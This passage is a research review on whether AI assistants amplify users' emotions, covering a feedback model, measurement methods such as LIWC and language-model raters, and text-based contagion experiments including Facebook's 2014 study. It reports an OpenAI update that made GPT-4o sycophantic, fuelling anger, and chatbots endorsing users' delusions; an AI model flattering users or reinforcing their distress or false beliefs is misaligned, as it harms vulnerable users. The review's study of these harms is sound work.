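# Can language models amplify users' emotions, and how would we measure it?

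## What it means for an assistant to amplify an emotion

An AI assistant amplifies an emotion when its replies make a user's existing feeling stronger or longer-lasting than it would otherwise have been. Damping is the opposite effect, in which the feeling fades faster than it otherwise would. An assistant can amplify or damp pleasant feelings, such as excitement about a business idea, as well as unpleasant ones, such as anger at a landlord. This matters in practice because people now take ordinary troubles to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites research estimating that nearly a quarter of American adults use such systems for mental health support.

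Suppose a user types this after work: "My colleague presented my analysis to the whole team as his own, and my manager thanked him for it. I'm furious." An assistant could match the anger: "That is outrageous. He took your work and stood there enjoying the thanks. Anyone would be livid." It could stay neutral and give practical advice: "If you still have the original file, its date will show who wrote it. You could send it to your manager." Or it could soothe the user: "It makes sense that this stings. You don't have to settle it tonight, and it may be easier to raise once you've slept."

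We can't tell from the wording of these replies which one will leave the user angriest an hour later. The outraged reply might make the user angrier, or it might end the anger because the user feels that someone has finally taken their side. The practical reply might calm the user by giving them something to do, or infuriate them by skipping over the insult.

### Feelings and their expression

Psychologists use the word affect for how a person feels at a given time, including short emotions, such as a flash of anger, and moods that last for hours. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. The psychologist James Russell proposed a model of affect built on these two dimensions in 1980, and Chi and colleagues draw on it for their own measure. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is usually low.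 If a user goes from fury to dejection, a study that measured only valence would miss the change, while one that measured anger would record a large fall.

Felt emotion is what a person experiences, and researchers usually learn about it by asking. Expressed emotion is what shows in the person's writing. The two often differ. A furious user may type a civil second message because they have started drafting an email to a manager, and still be just as angry. Conversation records contain only expressed emotion, and the usual way of scoring it, by counting positive and negative words, has its own problems.

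### Contagion and the things it resembles

Emotional contagion occurs when one party's expressed emotion causes another to feel a similar one. *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation* describes two routes. In mimicry, people automatically imitate the faces, voices and postures around them, and feedback from their own expressions then produces the feeling. In social appraisal, people treat someone else's reaction as information about the situation, so a friend's alarm suggests there may be something to be alarmed about.

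A text assistant has no face to imitate, so it is more likely to amplify emotion through social appraisal than through mimicry. In *Making Sense of Emotional Contagion*, Isern-Mas and Gomila argue that contagion can happen without any motor mimicry, depending on context. For example, the user with the thieving colleague might half wonder whether they are being oversensitive, then stop wondering when the reply treats the incident as an outrage.

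Several other things look like contagion in a transcript.

- **Copied words.** A user who picks up "outrageous" from a reply has certainly borrowed a word, and may or may not have caught a feeling. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* makes the general point that a change in behaviour alone does not prove contagion, and gives contagious yawning as an example of mere imitation.
- **Empathy.** *How do emotionally intelligent individuals react to other people's emotions?* defines this broadly, as the capacity to imagine, experience and understand what someone else is feeling. A person can understand a friend's rage very well and stay calm.
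- **Social comparison.** People judge their own lives against other people's, and this can push feelings the opposite way from contagion, as when a friend's happy holiday photographs make the viewer miserable.
- **Reaction to news.** If a reply mentions that the colleague has probably broken company policy, and the user gets angrier, the fact may have done the work whatever the tone.

An assistant mirrors a user when it expresses the emotion the user has just expressed. The term describes only the assistant's text, not its effect on the user. Amplification can occur without mirroring or contagion. For example, a cold, bureaucratic reply that expresses no anger could still make a furious person angrier.

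### Stronger than what?

Anger fades by itself. If a user rates their anger at 60 out of 100 before a conversation and 28 afterwards, the assistant appears to have calmed them. But if their anger would have dropped to 20 had they gone for a walk instead, the conversation amplified it by the definition above. Identifying amplification therefore requires a comparison with a counterfactual, which is what the same person would have felt under other circumstances. Nobody can observe that for a single person. Researchers can only estimate it, most reliably by randomly assigning people to different conditions and comparing the groups.

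Researchers also have to choose what to compare a reply with. Comparing it with no assistant helps show whether people should take their anger to a chatbot at all, while comparing it with a different reply from the same assistant helps show how developers should build one. The two comparisons could give different results. All three replies might leave the furious user less angry than an evening of silent brooding would, even if the outraged reply left the user angrier than the soothing one did.

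Chi and colleagues use another standard, which counts a reply as amplifying if it raises the emotional temperature above that of the user's message or extends the focus on the distressing material. An OpenAI model wrote about 8,900 replies to Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice, and 18.6% of them were amplifying by this standard. This is a sensible way to describe text, and it doesn't require guessing at a counterfactual. But it leaves out the user's feelings, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured properties of replies, not emotional outcomes. The two standards can also classify the same reply differently. A reply slightly less angry than the user's message would not raise the temperature, yet it could keep the user angrier than a neutral reply would have.

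Research on false beliefs faces the same difficulty. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who showed delusional thinking, and notes that the users' beliefs might have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. Even when a reply seems to encourage a delusion, we can't conclude that a different reply would have done better. Contradicting the delusion, for example, often fails.

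Whether an assistant amplifies an emotion can also depend on when the emotion is measured. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, describes what it calls reassurance escalation, in which an always-available assistant gives unlimited reassurance. Each reassurance reduces the user's anxiety for a while, but with repetition the user demands more. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure it. If it is right, the same replies could reduce anxiety within one conversation and amplify it over a month.

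### A simple loop

A little algebra helps to keep these ideas apart. Measure the user's feeling as a distance from their usual state, so that 0 means "back to normal" and 100 is as strong as the feeling gets. Then assume two rules:

next feeling = *r* × present feeling + *b* × emotion in the reply

emotion in the reply = *g* × present feeling

Here *r* is how much of a feeling survives from one turn to the next without outside influence, *b* is how strongly the reply's emotion acts on the user, and *g* is how strongly the assistant mirrors. Putting the second rule into the first gives

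next feeling = (*r* + *bg*) × present feeling

so each turn multiplies the feeling by *r* + *bg*, and five turns multiply it by that number to the fifth power. The table starts the user at 60, with *r* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2. The values are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Style of reply | *g* | Multiplier | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | −0.5 | 0.70 | 42 | 21 | 10 |
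| No mirroring | 0 | 0.80 | 48 | 31 | 20 |
| Mild mirroring | 0.3 | 0.86 | 52 | 38 | 28 |
| Exact mirroring | 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Exaggerated mirroring | 1.2 | 1.04 | 62 | 67 | 73 |

Only exaggerated mirroring makes the feeling grow. Mild mirroring still amplifies it, because the user ends at 28 when neutral replies would have brought them to 20. Someone watching that conversation would correctly see the user calming down, but would miss that neutral replies would have calmed them more.

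A feeling stops fading when *g* reaches (1 − *r*)/*b*, which is 1 with these values. For a more suggestible user, with *b* = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.4.

*Description of the emotional states of communicating people by mathematical model* (Górecka, Foryś and Piotrowska, 2015) traces the first rule to the psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray. Gottman observed 73 married couples, each talking for 15 minutes about a difficult subject, and scored every turn by its positive signals minus its negative ones. In the resulting equations, a spouse's next score is *r* times their present score, plus an influence from the partner, plus a constant that determines where the spouse's score settles when nobody influences them. Measuring feelings from the user's usual state, as above, removes the constant. Gottman scored behaviour, so applying the equations to feelings requires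 the extra assumption that people who send negative signals feel bad.

Psychologists measure something close to *r*, which they call emotional inertia. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* defines it as how strongly the intensity of an emotion at one time predicts its intensity at the next. *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV* found a carryover from one day to the next of about 0.45 for negative emotions and 0.38 for positive ones. *Overnight negative emotion inertia is moderated by evening cortisol levels* notes that researchers also find positive values over seconds, minutes and hours. None of these figures gives the *r* of a chat, because the value depends on the time between measurements and, in daily life, already includes the effects of other people's reactions.

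Real feelings also have limits and outside causes. A manager's apology midway through the conversation, for example, may change how the user feels. A constant multiplier of 1.04 would eventually make anger grow without limit. Górecka and colleagues avoid this by letting the partner's influence level off as emotions become extreme. In their model, two people who strongly reinforce each other can have two stable resting points, one good and one bad, and where they end up depends on how they started. If one party's influence counteracts the other's emotion, as a soothing assistant's would, the model has a single resting point and always returns to it.

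A chatbot's earlier replies seem to influence its later ones, at least in the beliefs it expresses. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot message endorsing a delusion predicted more such messages from the chatbot. In their statistical model, this self-influence had a larger accumulated effect than any other pathway, including the user's influence on the chatbot. The simple loop leaves out self-influence, since each reply depends only on the user's latest message. If we add half of the previous reply's emotion to each new reply, then with mild mirroring the user ends the five turns at 36 instead of 28.

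Momentum can also help the user. *Stable Relationships* (Ganzfried, 2022) applies a version of the couples' equations to how much two people like each other. At every step, each person's level moves some fraction of the way towards the other's. As long as the two fractions add up to more than zero and less than two, the pair settles at a weighted average of their starting levels. If one person never moves, the other ends up at that person's level. *From partner synchrony to corner support*, which is about dancers and boxers, describes the human equivalent, in which a partner who stays calm instead of mirroring distress provides information that limits escalation.

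Finally, in the loop, a reply affects the user only through the emotion it expresses. Chi and colleagues found that models often support a user's anger calmly, by agreeing with the user's interpretation of events. For example, "He clearly doesn't respect you" contains no heated language but states a motive as fact. A model could therefore amplify an emotion this way even if *g* is low.

### Why mirroring is not enough

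In the loop, *g* is always multiplied by *b*. If *b* is zero because the user pays no attention to the machine's tone, even exaggerated mirroring leaves them at 20, as neutral replies would. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that companion chatbots mirror their users. Evidence of this kind is therefore only about *g*.

Simulations also don't measure *b* for a person. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) ran 300 conversations between two copies of an OpenAI model, one of them playing the user, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, which demonstrates a feedback loop only in text.

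*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a chatbot can mirror users' sentiment while that sentiment becomes less extreme. Participants talked with a chatbot about assigned topics, and the sentiment of both sides was scored from 0 to 10. For each extra point in the participant's sentiment, the chatbot's rose by 0.59, which is substantial mirroring. Yet participants' messages grew more positive during conversations about negative topics and slightly less positive during conversations about positive ones. The chatbot may have caused some of this, since its tone was more positive than the participant's in 90% of cases. But someone told to describe a time they felt depressed will start with low sentiment, which has little room to move except up. The comparison group wrote only one journal entry per topic, so it can't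 show whether the chatbot damped participants' emotions or their sentiment would have drifted towards the middle anyway.

Recording feelings at every turn also fails to show whether the replies influence the user. For the mildly mirrored user, a researcher would find a multiplier of 0.86, which could come from a person with *r* = 0.8 whom the replies influence or a person with *r* = 0.86 whom they don't. The researcher has to vary the replies to tell these two cases apart.

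### Amplification and average mood

Suppose one user starts 60 points above their usual state and another starts 60 points below. Five neutral replies would bring them to +20 and −20, while five mildly mirroring replies would bring them to +28 and −28. The average starts and ends at zero either way, so comparing average mood would show no effect of mirroring. Amplification appears in how strongly the later feeling depends on the earlier one. About 0.33 of each starting point remains after neutral replies, and about 0.47 remains after mirroring ones.

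An assistant can also shift users' average mood, which is a separate effect. Suppose the mirroring assistant also adds 20 points of cheerfulness to every reply. After five turns both users are about 15 points higher, at +43 and −13, and the dependence on the starting point is still 0.47. The unhappy user is now less unhappy than with neutral replies, because the cheerfulness outweighs the mirroring, while the happy user's feeling is more than twice as strong as with neutral replies. A study needs to measure both the average shift and the dependence on the starting point to work out what happened to either user.

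*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companions intensify whatever emotional state the user brings, which would explain why some users report relief and others harm. The study is based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. The average change in emotion across such users could well be near zero. But interviews without a comparison group can't establish whether the AI amplifies emotions, since people who arrive in a bad way might have got worse regardless.

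### Training on what people prefer

The way developers train assistants gives a reason to expect some mirroring. In preference training, a model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come from people or from a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI listed "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions" among the results. The company began withdrawing the update after three days and thought the ratings had probably contributed to the problem, along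 with other changes. A furious user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that shares their outrage, but the rating doesn't measure how angry they are later.

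## Measuring what a person feels

The most direct way to find out how angry a user is after a conversation is to ask them. Researchers usually check other measures against people's own answers, since nobody else has access to the feeling. But asking takes time, can change the answer, and is impossible when researchers have only old chat logs.

### Asking people

A momentary rating is a single question about the present, such as "How angry are you right now, from 0 to 100?" It takes seconds to answer, so a researcher can ask it right before and after a chat. But it is imprecise, because someone whose anger hasn't changed might answer 55 once and 65 the next time. It also measures only the feeling in the question.

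Questionnaires reduce the imprecision by combining several items. These four are common in research on mood and mental health:

| Questionnaire | Items | Content | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) | 20 | Ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings | Set by the researcher, from "right now" to the past year |
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | 9 | Symptoms of depression | Past two weeks |
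| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | 7 | Worry and other symptoms of anxiety | Past two weeks |
| WHO-5 (World Health Organization well-being index) | 5 | Feeling cheerful, calm, rested and so on | Past two weeks |

Of these, only the PANAS suits a single conversation, but it has no item for calm or sadness. Most of its items are activated feelings, such as "inspired" and "nervous". If a soothing reply left a furious user feeling peaceful, the negative score would fall, but the positive score might not change.

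Questionnaires that ask about the past two weeks suit trials that last for weeks. Doctors use them with cut-offs, and a score of 10 on the PHQ-9 conventionally marks moderate depression. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) objects that such thresholds divide a continuous experience into categories. A user whose score goes from 10 to 9 drops below the threshold with hardly any change in how they feel.

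Researchers can also use experience sampling, which prompts people several times a day, at random or fixed times, to report their feelings. It records feelings in ordinary life and relies little on memory. In *The Language of Well-Being*, Jessie Sun and colleagues texted American students at noon, 3, 6 and 9 pm and asked about the previous hour. However, people skip prompts, and the moments a study captures may be unusual. In Sun's data, positive emotion averaged 3.46 out of 5 across all reports, but 3.62 in reports covering periods when the student had been talking a fair amount. Surveying chatbot users only when they open the app would carry a similar risk, since people are probably more likely to use a chatbot in some moods than in others.

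### How the answers go wrong

People may guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, sent volunteers in Malmö to a church, a shopping mall or a park, and showed others a video of one of these places. They measured mood before and after. The volunteers in Malmö knew the study was about how surroundings affect emotions, and the instructions for the video invited viewers to let it influence their mood. Someone who felt no different in the park could still have reported a better mood because they knew parks are supposed to have that effect. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because each group can guess a different answer. Participants who know they are testing a "supportive companion" can similarly guess that it is supposed to make them feel better.

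Politeness could also distort the answers. After discussing a problem with a chatbot for twenty minutes, someone may tell it they feel better just to be polite. It isn't clear how polite people are to software, but they would presumably be more polite to a warm assistant than to a curt one. A comparison of the two could therefore favour the warm one even if both had the same effect on feelings.

Asking people about their feelings can change those feelings. A question about anger can make someone notice that they are angry, or lead them to put the anger into words and so ease it a little. Jeong and colleagues followed 279 call-centre workers in South Korea, who rated their stress twice a day for 15 days. The average was 3.8 out of 10 on the first day and 3.0 over the whole period. On a longer questionnaire about perceived stress, the average fell from 18.3 before the study to 15.1 after it,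 about half a standard deviation, although the study was not testing any treatment. People may give higher scores while a scale is new to them, recording a voice diary three times a day may have been a relief, or work may have got easier. If the workers had also been using a chatbot, a before-and-after comparison would have made the entire drop look like the chatbot's effect.

### The dispute over counting words

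Word counting measures emotion from a person's text, without asking them how they feel. The usual program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has word lists for categories such as positive emotion, anger and sadness, which people compiled by judging which words belong in each. A text's score for a category is the percentage of its words that appear on that list. LIWC costs little to run, even on millions of messages, and always gives the same text the same score. A much-debated Facebook experiment published in 2014 used it to measure emotion in users' posts.

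The message from the user whose colleague stole the analysis has 21 words. A program that lists "furious" as negative and "thanked" as positive would score it 4.8% negative and 4.8% positive. But the manager thanked the colleague, which is part of the reason the user is angry.

Counting emotion words can misjudge what a person feels because it ignores context. In *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries*, Tov, Ng and colleagues (2013) point out that "having a good time" and "not having a good time" get the same positive score. They also describe an analysis of pager messages from 11 September 2001, in which anger words rose sharply through the day. Many of the "angry" messages were an automated technical alert containing the word "critical", sent repeatedly to one pager. In *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, Warren (2019) notes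 that "pretty" counts as positive even in "pretty terrible". Sun and colleagues cite a check in which readers judged that about 30% of 1,000 uses of LIWC emotion words, read in context, did not carry the intended meaning.

Mistakes like these might average out over enough text. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues tested this in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (2019), using four experience-sampling studies with a total of 311 young adults. They compared people's reports of how they felt during the day with the emotion words in their Facebook posts, and neither predicted the other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did predict people's feelings in every analysis, so the posts contained information about feelings that LIWC didn't detect.

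Kross and colleagues also used simulations to see whether a much larger dataset would help. With enough observations, statistically significant relationships between words and feelings emerged, but in three of the six models the relationship was opposite to what theory predicts. This is a problem for studies of millions of posts, where almost any difference is statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues found much the same in speech. Their students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Assistants transcribed what the students said, and the researchers matched the transcripts to the students' reports, which gave 1,579 pairs from 185 people. None of LIWC's emotion scores tracked changes in how a student felt, though the study was large enough to detect small relationships, with standardised coefficients of about 0.11 or 0.12. The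 number of words a student spoke tracked positive emotion better than any count of emotion words did, with a coefficient of 0.20.

Observers who listened to the recordings agreed with the students' own reports at 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. This comparison disadvantages LIWC more than the one with Facebook posts, because the observers heard laughter and tone of voice while the program had only a transcript. Like Facebook posts, chat messages have no tone of voice, so the Facebook result is the better guide to chat logs.

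LIWC's emotion counts track emotional differences between people slightly better than emotional changes in one person over time. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, the counts correlated with PANAS scores at only about 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means the two measures share 4% of their variation.

Several studies support LIWC as a measure of expressed emotion. *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (Kahn, Tobin and colleagues, 2007) showed that people use different emotion words when they write about sad and amusing memories, and when they react to sad and funny film clips. *Evaluating the Validity of Simplified Chinese Version of LIWC* (Zhao, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) found that a Chinese version agreed with human ratings of posts on the social network Weibo. LIWC did less well as a measure of felt emotion, even with the film clips.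 According to Tov and colleagues, positive words in Kahn's study correlated with how amused people said they were, but not with their positive mood on the PANAS, and negative words correlated with neither sadness nor negative mood.

Tov and colleagues' diary studies are probably the best evidence that LIWC scores are related to feelings. In the first, 206 students in Singapore described one good and one bad event every night for three weeks and rated their emotions. Students who used more negative words reported more sadness, anger and depression, and those who used more positive words reported more positive emotion. Anger words were related to anger even after the researchers accounted for the other emotions, though weakly (0.17). In the second study, 139 students wrote twice a week for eight weeks. Only the result for negative words replicated.

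Other comparisons between people also found stronger correlations for negative emotion than for positive emotion. Settanni and Marengo (2015), in *Sharing feelings online*, analysed a year of posts by 201 Italian Facebook users. Sadness words correlated at 0.32 with scores on a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, and positive words at 0.02. The correlation for all negative words was 0.40 among users aged 25 or under and 0.06 among older users. Settanni and Marengo suggest that older users may be more careful about the impression they give. *From Affect to Values* compared text-based scores with 230 people's reports of their past month, and found correlations of 0.18 for positive affect and 0.26 for negative affect.

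These findings are compatible with the null results because they concern differences between people, while the null results concern changes within one person. Pooling weeks or months of someone's writing can help a little in judging whether they are more distressed than other people, especially if they were writing about their own lives. To detect amplification, a researcher needs to know whether one person is angrier now than they were twenty minutes ago. Kross and Sun tested that kind of change, and word counting failed to detect it both times.

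### Human judges and language models

Human judges understand negation, sarcasm and stolen credit, but they are slow, they disagree, and they see only what the writer chose to show. Sun and colleagues started with three observers per student, but the average of their ratings was too unreliable, so they added three more.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the writer's own labels, the models averaged 0.40, readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and other readers averaged 0.28. The long list of emotions makes this a hard test, but the writers were labelling what they had expressed in the post,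 which should be easier for a reader to recover than what they felt.

Language models can read emotion at least as well as people do, and they cost far less. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) also reports close agreement between models and human raters. But agreement with readers is weak evidence that a model has identified what the user feels, since the model and ten human readers may all read a furious user's civil message as calm.

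More recent studies compare models' estimates with the writers' own reports, and the results are much better than for word counting. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition based on texts by American service workers, who had answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. The lower figure for arousal is unfortunate because arousal separates anger from sadness.

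Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with LIWC on the call-centre workers' voice diaries. Background information, such as age, personality and depression score, explained 13.2% of the variation in daily stress. Adding LIWC scores raised this to 16.9%, while adding GPT-5.2 scores raised it to 30.4%. LIWC was at a disadvantage because it doesn't support Korean and the diaries had to be machine-translated for it, but the gap is still large. GPT-5.2's scores also tracked changes within a person, since workers reported more stress on days when the model found more negative emotion than usual in their diaries.

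Bång and colleagues had people describe their feelings in five short phrases and fill in the PANAS. Among the 739 people who watched a video of a park or a mall online, the two groups differed by 0.75 standard deviations when a language model scored the phrases for valence, but by only 0.39 on the PANAS. The PANAS has no items for calm, which may be part of the reason. People may also have written what they thought a park should make them feel, which the model would have scored as a real change.

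All three studies asked people to describe how they felt, or how stressed they were, which makes their feelings much easier for a model to estimate. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with an email to their manager may not mention their feelings at all. None of the studies tested a model on ordinary chatbot messages, so correlations would probably be lower for classifiers that score everyday conversations, such as the one Anthropic has used on chats with its model Claude.

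A model can also track changes in a group's average feelings well but misjudge what individuals feel. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted how 9,977 baseball fans had rated their day at the stadium from their written comments. The daily averages of its predictions closely followed those of the fans' ratings (correlation 0.92). But a third of the individual predictions were off by more than a point, and on average they were about one point too low.

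A writer's own rating can be wrong when it disagrees with a model's prediction. One service worker wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and then chose high arousal and neutral valence on the rating grid, while the model predicted the most pleasant valence possible. The worker gave the same rating for every entry that Hryhoryeva and colleagues print, so habit may explain it better than mood does. Jeong and colleagues asked three clinicians to review cases where their system had wrongly predicted high stress, and the clinicians put about half of the blame on the stress questionnaire. But the clinicians read the same diaries as the system, so they could have been misled in the same way.

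### Signals from the body

Sensors can record heart rate or sweat second by second without interrupting a chat. These signals mostly reflect arousal, so they could show a user's fury subsiding but could not distinguish fury from delight. Exercise, coffee and a warm room also affect them. Sun and colleagues note that self-reports, physiological measures and behaviour usually agree only weakly. A slowing pulse is therefore no reason to overrule a user who says they are still furious.

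### What noise does to the estimate

All of these instruments contain some random error, which makes amplification look smaller than it is. In the simple loop, users kept about 0.33 of their starting feeling after five neutral replies and 0.47 after five mildly mirroring ones. The difference of 0.14 is the amplification a study would try to detect.

Suppose that users' true feelings at the start vary around their usual state with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the rating adds random error with a standard deviation of 20 as well. Half of the variance in the ratings is then real, which statisticians call a reliability of 0.5. Users who rate themselves at +40 truly average only +20, because error pushed many of their ratings up. After five neutral replies they are at about +6.6, and after five mirroring replies at about +9.4. The true fractions of the feeling that remain are therefore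 0.33 and 0.47, but a researcher who believes these users all started at +40 will calculate 0.165 and 0.235. This reduces the measured difference between the groups from 0.14 to 0.07.

Word counting would do far worse. If a word count correlates with the true feeling at 0.2 and the rest of its variance is noise, its reliability is 0.04, and the same difference shrinks to less than 0.01.

Questionnaires are noisy too, but not noisy enough to explain why word counts correlate with them at only 0.1 or 0.2. Bång and colleagues point out that unreliability limits how strongly any two measures can correlate. But even if half of the variation in a questionnaire were noise, a perfect word count would still correlate with it at about 0.7.

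Measurement errors that depend on the assistant's replies are worse than random ones because they can make an effect appear where none exists. If users copied an outraged assistant's words, they would use more angry words than users of a neutral assistant, even if they felt no angrier. A word count would wrongly record this as more anger, and a language model rating the messages might well make the same mistake. Collecting more conversations would not correct the error.

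## Experiments on emotion passing between people through text

Most of the evidence on whether emotion in a message changes its reader's feelings comes from people writing to other people. These experiments are about how strongly the emotion in a reply acts on the reader, which is *b* in the simple loop. The laboratory experiments are small but asked people how they felt, while the enormous Facebook experiment only counted words.

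### Chatting with someone who is upset

Hancock, Gee and colleagues (2008), in *I'm Sad You're Sad*, made one person sad and then measured the mood of someone who had chatted with them. They put 88 students in 44 same-sex pairs and kept partners apart before the chat. Each pair used instant messaging for 15 minutes, with instructions to find something in common and to discuss something that was worrying the other person. In 23 pairs, one student first watched the scene from *Sophie's Choice* in which a mother must give up one of her children to the Nazis, then listened to sad music and struggled with anagrams, some of them impossible, during the chat. In the other 21 pairs, one student first watched two friends making small talk, then listened to a Brandenburg concerto and worked on easy anagrams during the chat. The partner watched the small talk in every pair.

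The saddened students wrote less than the other group (213 words on average, against 278) and took longer per message (14 seconds, against 11). Sad words made up 0.37% of what they wrote, compared with 0.07% in the other group. That is still less than one sad word per student in the whole chat. But their partners rated them as less cheerful and also felt worse themselves, averaging 4.86 on a seven-point mood scale, against 5.62 for partners in the other group.

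The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for fifteen minutes with a stranger. But the study had only 44 partners, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. The mood scale included statements such as "I feel like I had a good day", which covers more than the present moment. Partners also filled in the PANAS, but Hancock and colleagues report the contagion result only for the mood scale.

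It isn't clear how the saddened students affected their partners' mood. Partners tended to feel worse when the saddened student used more negative words, but the correlations were weak and not statistically significant. The pace of the messages didn't predict the partner's mood either. One possibility is that the partners didn't catch any sadness, and just found it less enjoyable to chat with someone who typed slowly while working on impossible anagrams.

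In *Anger and happiness in virtual teams*, Cheshin, Rafaeli and Bos (2011) had more control over the messages because they scripted them. Their 394 students played a game for about an hour in teams of four, negotiating trades of "shapes" by text alone. In most teams, one member secretly worked for the researchers and pasted in prepared sentences that were either angry ("Your offer really makes me mad!") or happy ("It is a pleasure doing business with you!"). In 25 control teams, all four members were ordinary participants. Everyone rated their mood before and after the game on a short version of the PANAS, from 1 to 7.

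| Teammate | Negative mood before | Negative mood after |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1.73 | 2.68 |
| No scripted teammate | 1.70 | 3.23 |
| Angry | 1.64 | 3.62 |

Negative mood rose in every group, presumably because negotiating under time pressure is unpleasant. Compared with the control teams, people with a cheerful teammate ended up in a better mood and people with an angry one in a worse mood. Without the control teams, a cheerful teammate would have appeared to make people feel worse. Cheshin and colleagues put the gap between the happy and angry conditions at 0.86 standard deviations.

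This is good evidence that text can change how people feel, but weaker evidence that anger is contagious. The four items in the negative score were "scared", "nervous", "guilty" and "irritable", and only the last is close to anger. The angry messages were also aimed at the reader. Someone who reads "Your offer really makes me mad!" may feel nervous or guilty because a teammate is cross with them, without becoming angry themselves.

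The teammate's behaviour also mattered. Half of the scripted teammates bargained hard and half gave in easily, whatever their tone. Angry messages left people in a worse mood when the sender gave in easily (3.84) than when the sender bargained hard (3.40), which Cheshin and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between words and behaviour. However, their figures for the happy teammates are inconsistent. In the table of separate conditions, negative mood was lowest among people whose happy teammate bargained hard, which is also a mismatch, but the combined averages match the table only if the two happy conditions are swapped.

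A more recent experiment replaced the human accomplice with a computer program. Kane, van Swol and Sarmiento-Lawrence (2023), in *Emotional contagion in online groups as a function of valence and status*, had 235 students discuss a social issue in an online chat, where the program played a partner who used positive or negative emotional language. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The partner's language changed both the positive and the negative emotions that students reported, and students used more negative language when the partner did. Copying negative language helped explain the change in feeling when the partner supposedly had higher status, but not when the partner was an equal. This is some evidence that copying a partner's words and taking on their feelings are not the same thing. The experiment compared a positive partner with a negative one, so it doesn't show whether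 one or both changed how students felt relative to a neutral partner.

### What Facebook did

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered 689,003 people's News Feeds, the streams of friends' posts that users see when they log in. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, and the journal later added an expression of concern about consent.

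The experiment used LIWC, the word-counting program, to classify friends' posts as positive if they contained at least one positive word and negative if they contained at least one negative word. It classified 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative.

One group of users then saw fewer positive posts. Each time they loaded the feed, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on their user ID. The omitted posts stayed on friends' own pages and might appear the next time the user loaded the feed. A second group saw fewer negative posts in the same way.

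Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts picked at random. A user who lost 10% of positive posts was compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts, because 46.8% of posts were positive. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something during the week. LIWC scored their writing, which totaled over 3 million posts and 122 million words. The groups had not differed in the week before the experiment.

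| Change to the feed | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. The average participant wrote roughly 200 words that week, so the largest effect in the table amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. The two largest changes both had an effect size of 0.02.

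People also wrote less when their feeds were less emotional. Those shown fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as the control group, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. Kramer and colleagues call this a withdrawal effect. They analysed percentages of words because a plain count of positive words would have fallen simply from people writing less.

Two of the paper's statistics look wrong. For the rise in positive words, it reports t = 2.19 and P < 0.003, but a t of 2.19 in a sample this size corresponds to a P of about 0.03. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but by much less. For the rise in negative words, the paper reports t = 2.71 and an effect size of 0.001. The calculation that reproduces the other three effect sizes gives about 0.01 here, so the well-known 0.001 figure is probably ten times too small.

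### Words, copying and envy

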